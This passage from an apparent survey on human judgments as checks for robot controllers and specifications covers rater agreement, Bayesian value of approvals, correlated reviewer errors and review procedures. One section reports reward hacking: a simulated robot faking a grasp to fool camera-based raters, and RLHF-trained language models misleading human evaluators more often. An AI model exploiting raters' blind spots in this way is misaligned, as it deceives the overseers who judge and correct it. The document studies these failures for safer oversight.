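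Asking raters which of two runs is better avoids one source of disagreement, since a harsh rater and a generous one can still prefer the same run. Wan and colleagues describe RoboArena, an evaluation project that combines double-blind comparisons of this kind into a ranking of controllers. Blinding stops raters from favouring a controller they know, but it can't correct an illusion that all raters share. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the best controller is safe enough to use.

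### Making outcomes easier to judge

Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing detailed success criteria before the first run. In the ice example, raters could disagree about whether a run satisfies "The robot poured the ice into the sink". They prefer a criterion that also requires the robot to pick up the cup, pour out all the ice and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. Ideally, the person who designed the behaviour writes the criterion and somebody else applies it, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps.

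They also advise evaluators to answer a list of yes-or-no questions for each run. One controller for flipping and serving a pancake succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs. The answers showed that it had picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake every time, and that most of its failures came when it tried to lift the pancake. Such a list replaces a vague question about quality with several that have clearer answers, such as whether the robot collided with anything.

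Following the advice to have the same person or group do all the evaluations makes scores more consistent, which helps when comparing two controllers. But if one person rates every run, nobody can calculate kappa, and that person's habitual errors affect the whole evaluation.

Good raters can't make up for a poor choice of runs either. One of the shirt-folding controllers in the same paper succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a set of starting positions. After the researchers reorganised their laboratory, it failed all eight runs from the same positions. Even perfect agreement on the first 20 runs would not have helped raters predict those failures.

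### Human verdicts as the standard for automated checkers

Human ratings are expensive, so researchers use them to build cheaper substitutes. *No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues, compares methods on availability (how cheaply, early and often people can use a method to reach a verdict) and credibility (how much they can learn about the task from a high score). It finds that credibility falls as availability rises.

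Several methods turn human verdicts into an automated checker. In reward sketching, a person watches a recorded run and draws a curve showing how close the robot is to finishing at each moment. A model learns from a small number of these curves and then scores a much larger collection of runs. In GigaWorld-1, people rate generated videos on a four-level scale, and a vision-language model learns to reproduce their ratings. According to Wan and colleagues, how much is lost by replacing human raters with a model depends on how far the new runs are from the ones the model learned from.

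Researchers test these checkers by measuring their agreement with human labels on a fixed set of runs, by training a controller with the checker and seeing how well it performs, or by searching for behaviour that the checker scores too highly. The first method treats the human labels as correct. Suppose that 20 of 100 runs are failures, and the people labelling them miss 6 but make no other mistakes. A perfect automated checker would agree with the labels on 94 runs, while one that copied every human mistake would agree on all 100. Agreement with people therefore can't show that a checker is more accurate than they are, and it can rank a more accurate checker below a less accurate one.

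A study that uses human labels as its standard should therefore report how accurate they are, at least on a sample where sensors or closer inspection can establish what happened. To do this, it must also define success, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that many papers don't define it.

How much label error matters depends on what the verdict is for. The survey includes examples of at least four uses.

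| Use of the verdict | Example from the survey | What a wrong approval does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selecting or weighting training data | Sirius gives recorded operator interventions different weights before training on them | adds one bad example to many others |
| Ranking controllers | RoboArena combines preferences between pairs of runs | changes the order if such errors favour one controller |
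| Rewarding a controller in training | a model of human preferences supplies the reward | teaches the controller to repeat the behaviour |
| Deciding during a run whether to intervene | in HG-DAgger, a driver takes over from the controller in unsafe states | lets the unsafe action happen |

In the first two uses, occasional random errors partly cancel out. Errors matter more in the last two. Someone supervising a live run has to judge before the outcome is visible, and Wan and colleagues point out that a single wrong action can damage the hardware. Mistakes can also affect later runs. HG-DAgger uses the moments when the driver took over to set the level of uncertainty at which the controller flags a problem. If drivers habitually react late, that level will probably be too high.

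When a verdict is used as a reward, training pushes the controller towards behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the verdict is wrong.

### Training a controller to exploit what raters miss

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training controllers from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A model learned to predict their choices, and the controller then learned to get high scores from that model. The researchers repeated this cycle as the controller improved.

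*Learning from Human Preferences*, OpenAI's announcement of the work, describes a failure of this method. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people judging the clips couldn't tell the difference because they saw a flat image from one viewpoint. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

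Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns approval, and a fake grasp can be much easier to learn than a real one, so the robot in this case need not have intended to deceive anyone.

When ratings are used to train a robot, errors that raters share do more harm than individual ones. Suppose three people rate each run and the reward is the share who approve. The robot's real attempts at grasping succeed half the time, so they earn 0.5 on average. A pose that only looks like a grasp earns 0.33 if it fools one rater, so training moves away from it. If it fools all three, it earns 1 every time, and training moves towards it. Adding more raters with the same camera view would not change this.

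Further training can also invalidate an earlier measurement of the raters. Suppose 1,000 runs from an early version of the controller include 200 real grasps, 790 obvious failures and 10 poses that look like grasps. Raters who are fooled only by the poses accept 10 of the 800 failures, a miss rate of about 1%. They agree on every run, so their kappa is 1. If training then makes the pose the controller's usual behaviour, the same raters will accept nearly every failure. Their kappa will still be 1, unless they accept every run, in which case it is undefined.

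*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) has since measured this effect in language models. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained on a reward based on human feedback. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems, although the model had not become better at the tasks. These figures don't transfer to robots, where physics limits which behaviours are possible and sensors can often check the result.

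The endoscope study is a more reassuring example of controllers that learned from human verdicts. The third and fourth generations learned from failed runs as well as successful ones. For the last 35% of each failed run they used, the researchers set the training target to stop moving forward. A run that the operator wrongly recorded as a failure could therefore have taught the controller to stop when it should have continued. Success on the silicone model rose from 8 of 21 runs in the second generation to 17 of 21 in the fourth, and the video reviewers confirmed all those successes.

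Success would have been hard to fake here because the tip either passes through the opening or doesn't. However, the experiment had no position sensor to check the raters' verdicts, and the raters saw only the endoscope's footage. Researchers could test whether training on human verdicts leads a robot to exploit raters' blind spots by comparing the verdicts with force or position sensor readings before and after that training.

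## What a human approval is worth as a safety check

When an organisation lets a learned controller run because people approved its specification, it relies on an argument with four premises:

1. A checker usually catches a faulty specification.
2. Several checkers together catch more faults than one.
3. The checkers' errors are independent, so a fault that gets past one person is no more likely than any other fault to get past the next.
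4. The specifications and situations that people review resemble those that matter in use.

If all of this were true, a few approvals would make a fault in the specification very unlikely. But a controller can violate a sound specification. The racing-game controller described earlier still broke its speed limit in 17% of runs after retraining.

"Safe enough" also needs a numerical threshold. In the calculations below, the organisation accepts at most a 1% chance that an approved specification is faulty. That threshold is arbitrary, and it would be lax for a machine that could kill someone.

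### What one approval adds

Suppose that 10% of the specifications that reach a checker are faulty, and that the checker misses 60% of the faulty ones and falsely rejects 30% of the correct ones. These rates are hypothetical and somewhat more pessimistic than the averages from Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, which the table below includes.

Out of 1,000 specifications, 100 are faulty, and the checker approves 60 of those. The checker also approves 630 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 690 approved specifications, 60 are faulty, so approval lowers the chance that a specification is faulty from 10% to 8.7%.

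This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a fault once the verdict is known. If π is the share of specifications that are faulty, m the miss rate and f the false rejection rate, then

P(faulty | approved) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of a fault before review are 1 to 9, and an approval multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, m / (1 − f), which is 0.6 / 0.7 or about 0.86. An approval is worth nothing if this ratio is 1, and worth more the lower the ratio is.

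An approval is evidence that a specification is sound only if the checker approves sound specifications more often than faulty ones. The first premise, that checkers usually catch faulty specifications, is therefore not quite enough for the argument. A checker who rejects 60% of faulty specifications usually catches them, but if the same checker also rejects 60% of sound ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and an approval provides no evidence either way.

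The next table compares several checkers, again with 10% of specifications faulty. The lenient and strict checkers are the imaginary ones from the earlier comparison of accuracy and miss rates.

| Checker | Miss rate | False rejection rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 10% |
| Illustrative checker | 60% | 30% | 0.86 | 8.7% |
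| Average in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment | 51% | 26% | 0.69 | 7.1% |
| Lenient | 60% | 10% | 0.67 | 6.9% |
| Strict | 10% | 60% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Excellent (hypothetical) | 5% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The lenient and strict checkers are equally accurate on an even mix of cases, but approval from the strict checker removes almost three quarters of the risk, while approval from the lenient one removes less than a third. Only the excellent checker brings the risk below 1% with a single approval. A checker who rejects 30% of sound specifications would need a miss rate of about 6% to do the same.

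The chance of a fault after approval depends mostly on how reliable the specifications were before review. If 28% were faulty, the share of researchers' formulas that were wrong in Greenman and colleagues' study, an approval from the illustrative checker would leave a 25% chance of a fault. If only 1% were faulty, it would leave a 0.86% chance. The organisation would then meet its 1% threshold, as it would have without the review.

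A rejection is weak evidence too. The illustrative checker rejects 310 of the 1,000 specifications, and 270 of those are sound. An engineering team that investigates the rejections will find that about seven out of eight are false alarms, and it may start to overrule the checker.

How the team handles rejections also affects what an approval means. If the team sends each rejected specification, unchanged, to one other checker and uses it if that person approves, 84% of the faulty specifications and 91% of the sound ones get through, and the chance of a fault in an approved specification rises back to 9.3%. If the team keeps asking until somebody approves, every specification eventually passes. So a record of an approval is hard to interpret unless it also shows how many people rejected the specification.

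### Majority votes and unanimous approval

Whether extra checkers help depends on how the organisation combines their verdicts. Suppose for now that three checkers work separately and make independent errors.

Under a majority vote, a faulty specification passes if at least two of the three people approve it. This happens with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so three people miss more faults than one. Requiring all three to approve lowers the probability to 0.6³ = 0.216, but a sound specification then passes with a probability of only 0.7³ = 0.343.

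| Rule | Faulty ones approved | Sound ones approved | Chance of a fault after approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 60% | 70% | 8.7% |
| Majority of three | 65% | 78% | 8.4% |
| Two, both approve | 36% | 49% | 7.5% |
| Three, all approve | 22% | 34% | 6.5% |
| Sixteen, all approve | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The majority's failure follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem concerns voters who all have the same probability of being right and whose errors are independent. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if that probability is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. The illustrative checker is right about only 40% of faulty specifications, so a majority of 101 such checkers, judging independently, would approve about 98% of them.

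A majority vote can raise overall accuracy without catching more faulty specifications. Suppose 10% of specifications are faulty and each checker gives the right verdict 67% of the time, which seems to meet Condorcet's condition that each voter be right more than half the time. A majority of three is then right 74% of the time, but the improvement comes entirely from approving more sound specifications. For a safety check, the condition has to hold on the faulty specifications alone, and it just fails at the 51% miss rate that Kaufman and colleagues measured. Voting among three people would leave that rate almost unchanged, at 51.5%.

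Requiring every checker to approve always lowers the number of faults that pass, but slowly if the checkers are poor. To cut the chance of a fault from 10% to 1%, the odds have to fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, a factor of 11. Each approval by an illustrative checker divides the odds by 7/6, so 16 approvals are needed. All 16 checkers would approve only about 30 of 9,000 sound specifications.

This result is sensitive to the assumed rates. With Kaufman and colleagues' averages, seven unanimous approvals would be enough and 12% of sound specifications would pass. With the strict checker, two would be enough and 16% would pass. Even in these better cases, the organisation would discard or re-examine more than four fifths of its sound specifications.

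Requiring unanimity is practical where a false alarm does little harm. Software researchers John Knight and Nancy Leveson give two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The Airbus A310 runs two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and backup procedures allow the aircraft to continue and land. Swedish State Railways used a similar pair of programs in the Gothenburg area, and a disagreement between them turned the signals red.

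Rejecting a robot's specification is a safe fallback, like the railway's, because the robot stays switched off. But the railway's two programs were presumably almost always right and rarely disagreed. The three illustrative checkers would reject two thirds of the sound specifications they saw, and an organisation under commercial pressure would probably not accept that for long.

### Faults that are hard for everyone

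The calculations above assume that when a specification is faulty, checkers miss the fault independently of one another. That can be false even if they never speak to each other. On the small grid, for example, if one person approves the faulty specification after picturing only the edge route, the next person is likely to make the same mistake.

Some faults are also harder to notice than others. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, 90% of participants missed the incorrect postcondition for one function, while 18% missed the incorrect postcondition for another. If two people miss a fault, it is probably hard to notice, so a third person will probably miss it too.

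Statisticians often use a beta-binomial model to represent how faults vary in difficulty. Each fault has its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and each checker independently misses the fault at that rate. The model has two parameters, the average miss rate μ and the correlation ρ between two checkers' verdicts on the same kind of specification. All faults are equally hard to spot when ρ = 0, while at ρ = 1 either all checkers catch a given fault or all miss it.

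If k checkers have already approved a faulty specification, the next one will approve it with probability

(a + k) / (a + b + k), where a = μ(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − μ)(1 − ρ)/ρ

For μ = 0.6 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, a is 1.4 and b is 0.93. The first checker misses 60% of faults, the second misses 72% of those, and the third misses 78% of the faults the first two missed. So 34% of faults get past all three checkers, compared with 22% if their errors were independent.

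Some sound specifications look suspicious to everyone, so checkers' verdicts on them can be correlated too. If that correlation is also 0.3, 46% of sound specifications pass all three checkers, compared with 34% if the checkers were independent. The review then rejects fewer sound specifications, but an approval is still weaker evidence of soundness than it would be without the correlations.

| Unanimous approvals | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed if ρ = 0.3 | Chance of a fault, independent | Chance of a fault, ρ = 0.3 |
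| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 36% | 43% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 22% | 34% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| 16 | 0.03% | 9% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The sixteenth checker in this model approves 95% of the faulty specifications that reach them and 96% of the sound ones, so their verdict barely helps to tell the two apart. Getting down to 1% would take about 30,000 unanimous approvals. That figure isn't meant literally, because it depends on the exact shape of the beta distribution near 1, but it shows that adding reviewers of the same kind can't make up for faults that nearly everyone misses.

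The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. It means the miss rate varies between faults with a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, and roughly one fault in six gets past more than 90% of checkers. The two postconditions from Kaufman and colleagues' experiment alone would imply a correlation of about 0.5, but they are an extreme contrast, so the correlation across all ten functions is probably lower. Someone with the individual answers from the 2024 grid experiment could at least roughly estimate the correlation for specifications, because 43 people judged the same ten.

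Two checkers who tend to miss different faults can catch more between them than two whose errors are independent. If each misses 60% of faults, as few as 20% could get past both, compared with 36% for independent errors. An organisation might get closer to the lower figure by pairing people who look for different things, such as one who examines deadlines and another who examines hazards. Adding a second person with the same training and instructions would more likely lead both to miss the same faults.

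### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers have relied on independent errors before, in a method called N-version programming. Several people or teams separately write a program from the same requirements document. The programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority's output. If the programs fail rarely and independently, two will almost never be wrong at once. Some advocates therefore argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that testers could assume an output was correct whenever two versions agreed.

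Knight and Leveson published a direct test of the independence assumption in 1986. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar points, checks fifteen conditions (such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests before entering the experiment.

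Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time.

However, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed, roughly ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates. Three or more failed on 704 inputs, when less than one such input was expected in the whole experiment. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

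Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and two programs from Irvine each failed on all 71 as well. A majority vote among these three would have had no fully correct output to choose on any of those inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from familiar misunderstandings. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer considered only one of these cases. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. Knight and Leveson didn't find that the requirements document had caused any of the shared faults. They report that the programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem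 had been hardest.

Advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described their work inaccurately. They had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one application, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They wrote that several versions might still be worth having if engineers allow for shared failures when they estimate reliability.

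### How far the result applies to human checkers

The tenfold excess was possible only because the programs failed so rarely, so it can't carry over to checkers. If two people each miss 60% of faults independently, both will miss 36% of them. The most they could both miss is 60%, which is only 1.7 times as high.

The correlation is a better basis for comparison. The counts that Knight and Leveson published give an average correlation of only about 0.02 between two programs' failures. This made an average pair fail together about 36 times as often as expected under independence, because each program failed on less than one input in a thousand on average. If two checkers each missed 60% of faults, the same correlation would raise the share that both miss only from 36% to about 36.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't support the specific value of 0.3 used above.

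Its evidence about causes is more relevant. People who worked separately made the same errors, and at least one of these errors was a failure to consider every case. A checker makes the same mistake when they approve a specification after imagining one successful route. Experience did not clearly prevent shared faults. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

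Checking differs from programming because a person judging work can recognise a mistake that they might have made when writing it. It is an empirical question whether people share as many errors when judging as when writing. The surveys of formal sentence patterns suggest that they sometimes do, because nearly everyone misread the same phrase.

Knight and Leveson also suggest that shared faults may be the most likely to survive debugging, because compilers and ordinary tests catch individual slips but miss faults that come from a common misconception. The same could happen to specifications. If engineers first use a program to remove the obvious faults, fewer faulty specifications will reach the human checker, but the checker will miss a larger share of them than in an experiment with unfiltered specifications. Multiplying the software's success rate by the person's would then overstate how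 well the two work together.

Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for programs whose required failure rate is extremely low. They consider the other arguments for the assumption too weak to accept it as an axiom. Human checkers, however, make mistakes often enough that their independence can be tested with hundreds of cases instead of billions, so an organisation that relies on several approvals has little excuse for assuming independence without testing it.

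The EU AI Act requires more than one human approval in one narrow area, remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, users of these systems may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule doesn't cover robot specifications. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists December 2027 as the new date for this class of high-risk systems, replacing August 2026.

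### When faults are rare

The cases reviewed in the experiments may not resemble those met in use. Real reviewers probably see far fewer faulty specifications than the participants did, and they may miss a larger share of them because they are rare.

Psychologists have found a large effect of this kind in visual search, where people look for a target in a cluttered image. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among overlapping pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were also much quicker to report correctly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

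The speed suggests that people miss rare targets because they stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, adds that people usually also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so they seem to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

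*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments in which trained radiologists and transport security officers also showed the effect. It also occurs when people compare two faces to decide whether they belong to the same person. There it persisted when participants could correct their answers, had to state how certain they were, or got a second look at the faces. Comparing faces is very different from searching a cluttered image, which makes it more plausible that the effect could extend to other kinds of checking.

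*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to reduce the effect and finds mixed evidence on whether having two people search helps. Forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at did not eliminate the effect.

In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. The students found more of these rare targets when extra displays known to contain a T were mixed in and they got feedback on those. But a later experiment with two kinds of target suggested that people improve mainly on the kind that appears often in the extra displays. If the same is true of checking specifications, practice at spotting missing deadlines might not help a reviewer notice a badly drawn hazard zone.

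It is still unknown whether the effect occurs with specifications. It might, because a checker looking for a losing route has to decide when to give up, just as a searcher does, and a long series of sound specifications could make the checker give up sooner. But a tool is in plain view in the image, while a checker has to think of the losing route. If checkers with no experience of rare faults already stop after finding one winning route, rarity may not make them stop much earlier.

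Siu and colleagues add that real users will have some idea of how often their system's specifications are sound, but specific examples they remember will probably influence them more than the actual rate. A reviewer who has just read about an accident might therefore be more suspicious than the statistics justify, at least for a while.

In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, rarity multiplied the odds of missing a target by about 5.7. As a rough calculation, suppose that the same shift applied to specifications, that 1% of them are faulty, and that the false rejection rate stays the same. The illustrative checker's miss rate would rise from 60% to about 90%. Since this checker approves only 70% of sound specifications, an approval would slightly raise the chance of a fault. That is hardly realistic, and Cox's point about false alarms suggests that the false rejection rate would fall too. If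 it fell to 5%, an approval would lower the chance of a fault from 1% to 0.95%.

The excellent checker from the earlier table would be affected more. Its miss rate would rise from 5% to about 23%, and the chance of a fault after approval would be 0.24% instead of 0.05%. So the rarity of faults could reduce reliability most when an organisation has a good reviewer who proved it on a test in which half the cases were faulty.

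Poor checking is also harder to notice when faults are rare. A person who reviews 500 specifications, 1% of them faulty, will see five faulty ones. If the person misses three, nobody may find out until a robot does something unexpected. The difference between missing three and missing one is small enough to be luck.

### Situations that nobody reviewed

A correct approval can also fail to apply in a different environment. In the capture-the-flag experiments, each verdict concerned a specification on one map. A robot in a warehouse or on a street encounters many layouts, including some that didn't exist when the reviewer looked at its rules.

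The sound specification for the small grid shows how a correct approval can fail as a safety check. The hazard is at (2,2), so the specification forbids the nine squares from (1,1) to (3,3), and a careful checker would rightly approve it. If the hazard moves to (3,2), the squares from (4,1) to (4,3) become deadly, but the specification still permits them. A robot that goes along the bottom edge and up the right side then loses while obeying every rule. Having more people check the specification against the original map would not have prevented this.

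Reviewing several situations helps only to a limited extent. Suppose that a specification is faulty in 5% of the situations that the robot will meet, and a reviewer judges it in 20 of them, picked at random. There is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 reveals the fault. But if the reviewer catches only 40% of the faults that they could see, the chance of catching one falls to 33%. Meanwhile, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 30% of sound cases would approve a completely sound specification in all 20 situations less than once in a thousand times. (Both figures assume that the reviewer's errors in different situations are independent.)

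Picking situations at random is difficult because the dangerous ones may be rare or new. Usually the best an organisation can do is record the conditions under which the reviewer judged the specification, such as where hazards can be and how fast people move, and treat the approval as expired when those conditions change. Changes to the controller matter too, especially further training on the reviewers' verdicts.

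## Review procedures that have been tried or proposed

The two procedures that researchers have tested on specification validation are changing the format of the specification and having people construct example routes before they answer. Neither significantly improved accuracy. A few other procedures have had some success with different tasks, such as searching images, and the rest are still proposals.

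| Procedure | Where researchers have tested it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English text or a decision tree instead of a formula | specification validation, 2023 | no significant difference in accuracy |
| Constructing example routes before answering | specification validation, 2024 | no significant difference in accuracy, about twice the time |
| Making people think before they accept advice | decisions with AI advice | more appropriate reliance, but people disliked it |
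| Inserting known targets and giving feedback | visual search | people found more rare targets, mainly of the inserted kind |
| Adding a second reviewer | visual search | mixed |
| Checklists, choosing between specifications, seeing borderline runs, training in edge cases | no known test on specification validation | unknown |

### English text and decision trees

In the 2023 experiment, the text version replaced the STL symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts. The decision tree showed the conditions as branches, as does the output of some programs that learn STL formulas from data. Format had no significant effect on accuracy, although Siu and colleagues had expected higher accuracy with the text and the tree than with the raw formula.

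The study could have missed a small effect. If the three formats were equally common, each received about 620 answers, and the margin of error for the difference between two formats is roughly 6 percentage points. An improvement of 10 points would probably have shown up, but one of 3 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Writing a specification in English removes unfamiliar symbols, but the reader still has to search for a bad route. Everyday language also encourages everyday reasoning, as Vinter and colleagues found with the Z specification language. In 2024, Hurley and colleagues cited that work as their reason for not giving participants a full translation, although they did write the operators as words.

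Participants only slightly preferred the text version. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the hardest format and others the easiest.

Siu and colleagues also suggest rewriting specifications into equivalent forms that are easier to use. There is little evidence so far about what to rewrite. Four participants in 2024 complained about nested operators, and the question with the lowest score contained a NOT. But other questions that contained NOT, and were neither longer nor more deeply nested, had typical scores.

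Reviewers could also check specifications drawn as diagrams. *ViSpec* (2015) presents a graphical tool for timing requirements and studies whether non-experts and industry engineers can write requirements with it. A study of writing can't show whether diagrams help reviewers, because someone who can draw a requirement correctly may still overlook what it permits.

### Constructing routes before answering

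Hurley and colleagues took their idea from education, where students often learn more from working on problems than from listening. They compared three groups.

| | No routes | Routes without feedback | Routes with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, after exclusions | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Average accuracy | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| Standard deviation | 13 points | 16 points | 16 points |
| Average time | 20 minutes | 36 minutes | 40 minutes |

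Participants in the two route groups had to draw three winning routes before approving or one losing route before rejecting. Every route was supposed to satisfy the specification. In the feedback group, a runtime monitor blocked any route that violated it. After three failed attempts in a row, participants could give up and guess.

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.453). (The paper prints an F statistic of 0.0804, which would mean p ≈ 0.92. An F of 0.804 fits the printed p, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. The result is not significant either way.)

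The groups in this experiment were too small to show whether drawing routes helps or hurts. A rough 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 14. A study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain.

The scoring also worked slightly against the feedback group because it counted any guess made after giving up as wrong, which happened on 8 of 160 questions. If half of those guesses were right, counting them would raise the group's accuracy by 2 or 3 points.

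Feedback did make the task less frustrating. Of the 14 participants who said afterwards that they had found it confusing or frustrating, eight had drawn routes without feedback, five had drawn no routes, and only one had received feedback. People often made mistakes. The monitor rejected 108 of the 506 routes (21%), and 34% of the routes submitted without a monitor broke the specification.

Drawing correct routes did not lead participants to correct verdicts, in large part because of the rule for approving. Suppose a participant has the faulty specification for the small grid and draws three routes. The first goes along the bottom edge and up the right side, the second goes up the left side and along the top, and the third repeats the first with one step back and forth. All three satisfy the specification and win, so a monitor would accept them. The participant therefore approves the faulty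 specification despite having followed every instruction.

To reject a faulty specification, a participant has to find a route that satisfies it but still loses, which takes more imagination. This helps explain why people who approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn correct routes than people who rejected it. Hurley and colleagues suspect that drawing routes focused people's attention on only some of the possibilities.

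A better rule might require reviewers to look for a losing route before approving a specification. Failing to find one wouldn't prove that the specification is sound, but the reviewer would at least have looked for evidence against it. Nobody seems to have tested this rule.

### Procedures from other kinds of checking

Some procedures force people to think before they decide. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which people relied on AI advice more appropriately when the interface made them engage with the problem, although they rated the experience negatively. A review by Becker and colleagues reports that in visual search, making people wait before answering did not stop them from missing rare targets. Extra thinking time probably helps most when people know what to look for, since a checker who spends it on a second and third winning route learns almost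 nothing.

An organisation could also insert specifications with known faults into a reviewer's normal work. Suppose a manager adds 25 of them to 500 real ones, and the reviewer rejects 10 of the 25. The estimated miss rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 41% to 77%. If the reviewer also finds two real faults, the best estimate is that there were five in total (2 / 0.4) and that the reviewer missed three. The manager then has to make sure that none of the 25 reaches a robot.

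Inserting faults also makes them more common, which might keep reviewers more alert. If 1% of the 500 real specifications are faulty, the insertions raise the share of faulty ones to almost 6%. Becker and colleagues found a similar benefit in visual search, but mainly for the kind of target they inserted often, so the benefit may not extend to real faults that differ from the inserted ones. The estimate of five faults has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the inserted faults are as hard to notice as the real ones.

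A program can generate such faults by making a small change to a sound specification, such as moving the edge of a forbidden area or deleting a clause. Someone then has to confirm that each changed version permits a loss, because some changes are harmless. For example, shortening the deadline on the small grid from 30 steps to 20 leaves the specification sound.

In double review with adjudication, two people check independently and a third settles their disagreements. If the third person is no better than the other two, this is equivalent to a majority vote. With the illustrative checkers from earlier, a majority vote would let through 65% of faulty specifications, compared with 60% for one checker alone. Adjudication has to add new information to be worth the effort. One way is to require anyone who rejects a specification to submit a route that satisfies it but has a bad outcome. A monitor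 can confirm that the route satisfies the specification, so the adjudicator only has to judge whether the outcome is bad. One valid route is then enough to reject the specification, however many people approved it.

Software engineers have long used checklists when they inspect code and requirements. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give examples of their yes-or-no lists for rating runs, but don't compare evaluators who use a list with those who don't. In a checklist for specifications, the wording of the questions would matter a great deal. A reviewer asked whether the faulty grid specification mentions every hazard would answer yes, but a reviewer asked how close it lets the robot come to each hazard would find that it allows a distance of one square, which is fatal.

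### Choosing between specifications

Siu and colleagues propose giving people several specifications and asking which one is valid. They hope this will avoid the bias towards approval, since no candidate is the default. But if every candidate is faulty, a forced choice guarantees a wrong approval, so people would need the option to reject them all.

Recent tools make such choices easier by showing people a run on which two candidates disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes how a program can find one for formulas in LTL over runs that end:

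1. It tries every short run, shortest first, and stops if one formula accepts the run and the other rejects it. If the program has a description of the robot's surroundings, it tries only runs that could really happen.
2. If no short run works, it converts each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it.
3. It combines the two automata into one that accepts a run only if exactly one of the originals does. Any run that this automaton accepts separates the two formulas. If it accepts none, the formulas mean the same thing.

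The person then judges whether the run is acceptable, and either answer eliminates one of the two formulas. Four answers are enough to narrow five candidates to one.

On the small grid, suppose one candidate forbids only (2,2) and another forbids all nine deadly squares. The shortest runs that distinguish them reach the goal in eight moves and pass next to the hazard. The person sees the robot lose and eliminates the faulty candidate without imagining the route or reading a formula. They only have to rate an outcome, which is usually easier than validating a specification.

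The method works only if the candidate specifications differ in the faulty clause. Suppose both forbid only (2,2), but one has a deadline of 30 steps and the other of 20. The program will show a route that takes between 21 and 30 steps, and that route may well go safely around the edge. In that case the person accepts it, and the hazard clause remains faulty.

A single wrong answer can also permanently eliminate a sound candidate, because the program discards a candidate after one answer. If a person misjudges one run in ten, a sound candidate that must pass four comparisons has a 66% chance of passing them all (0.9⁴).

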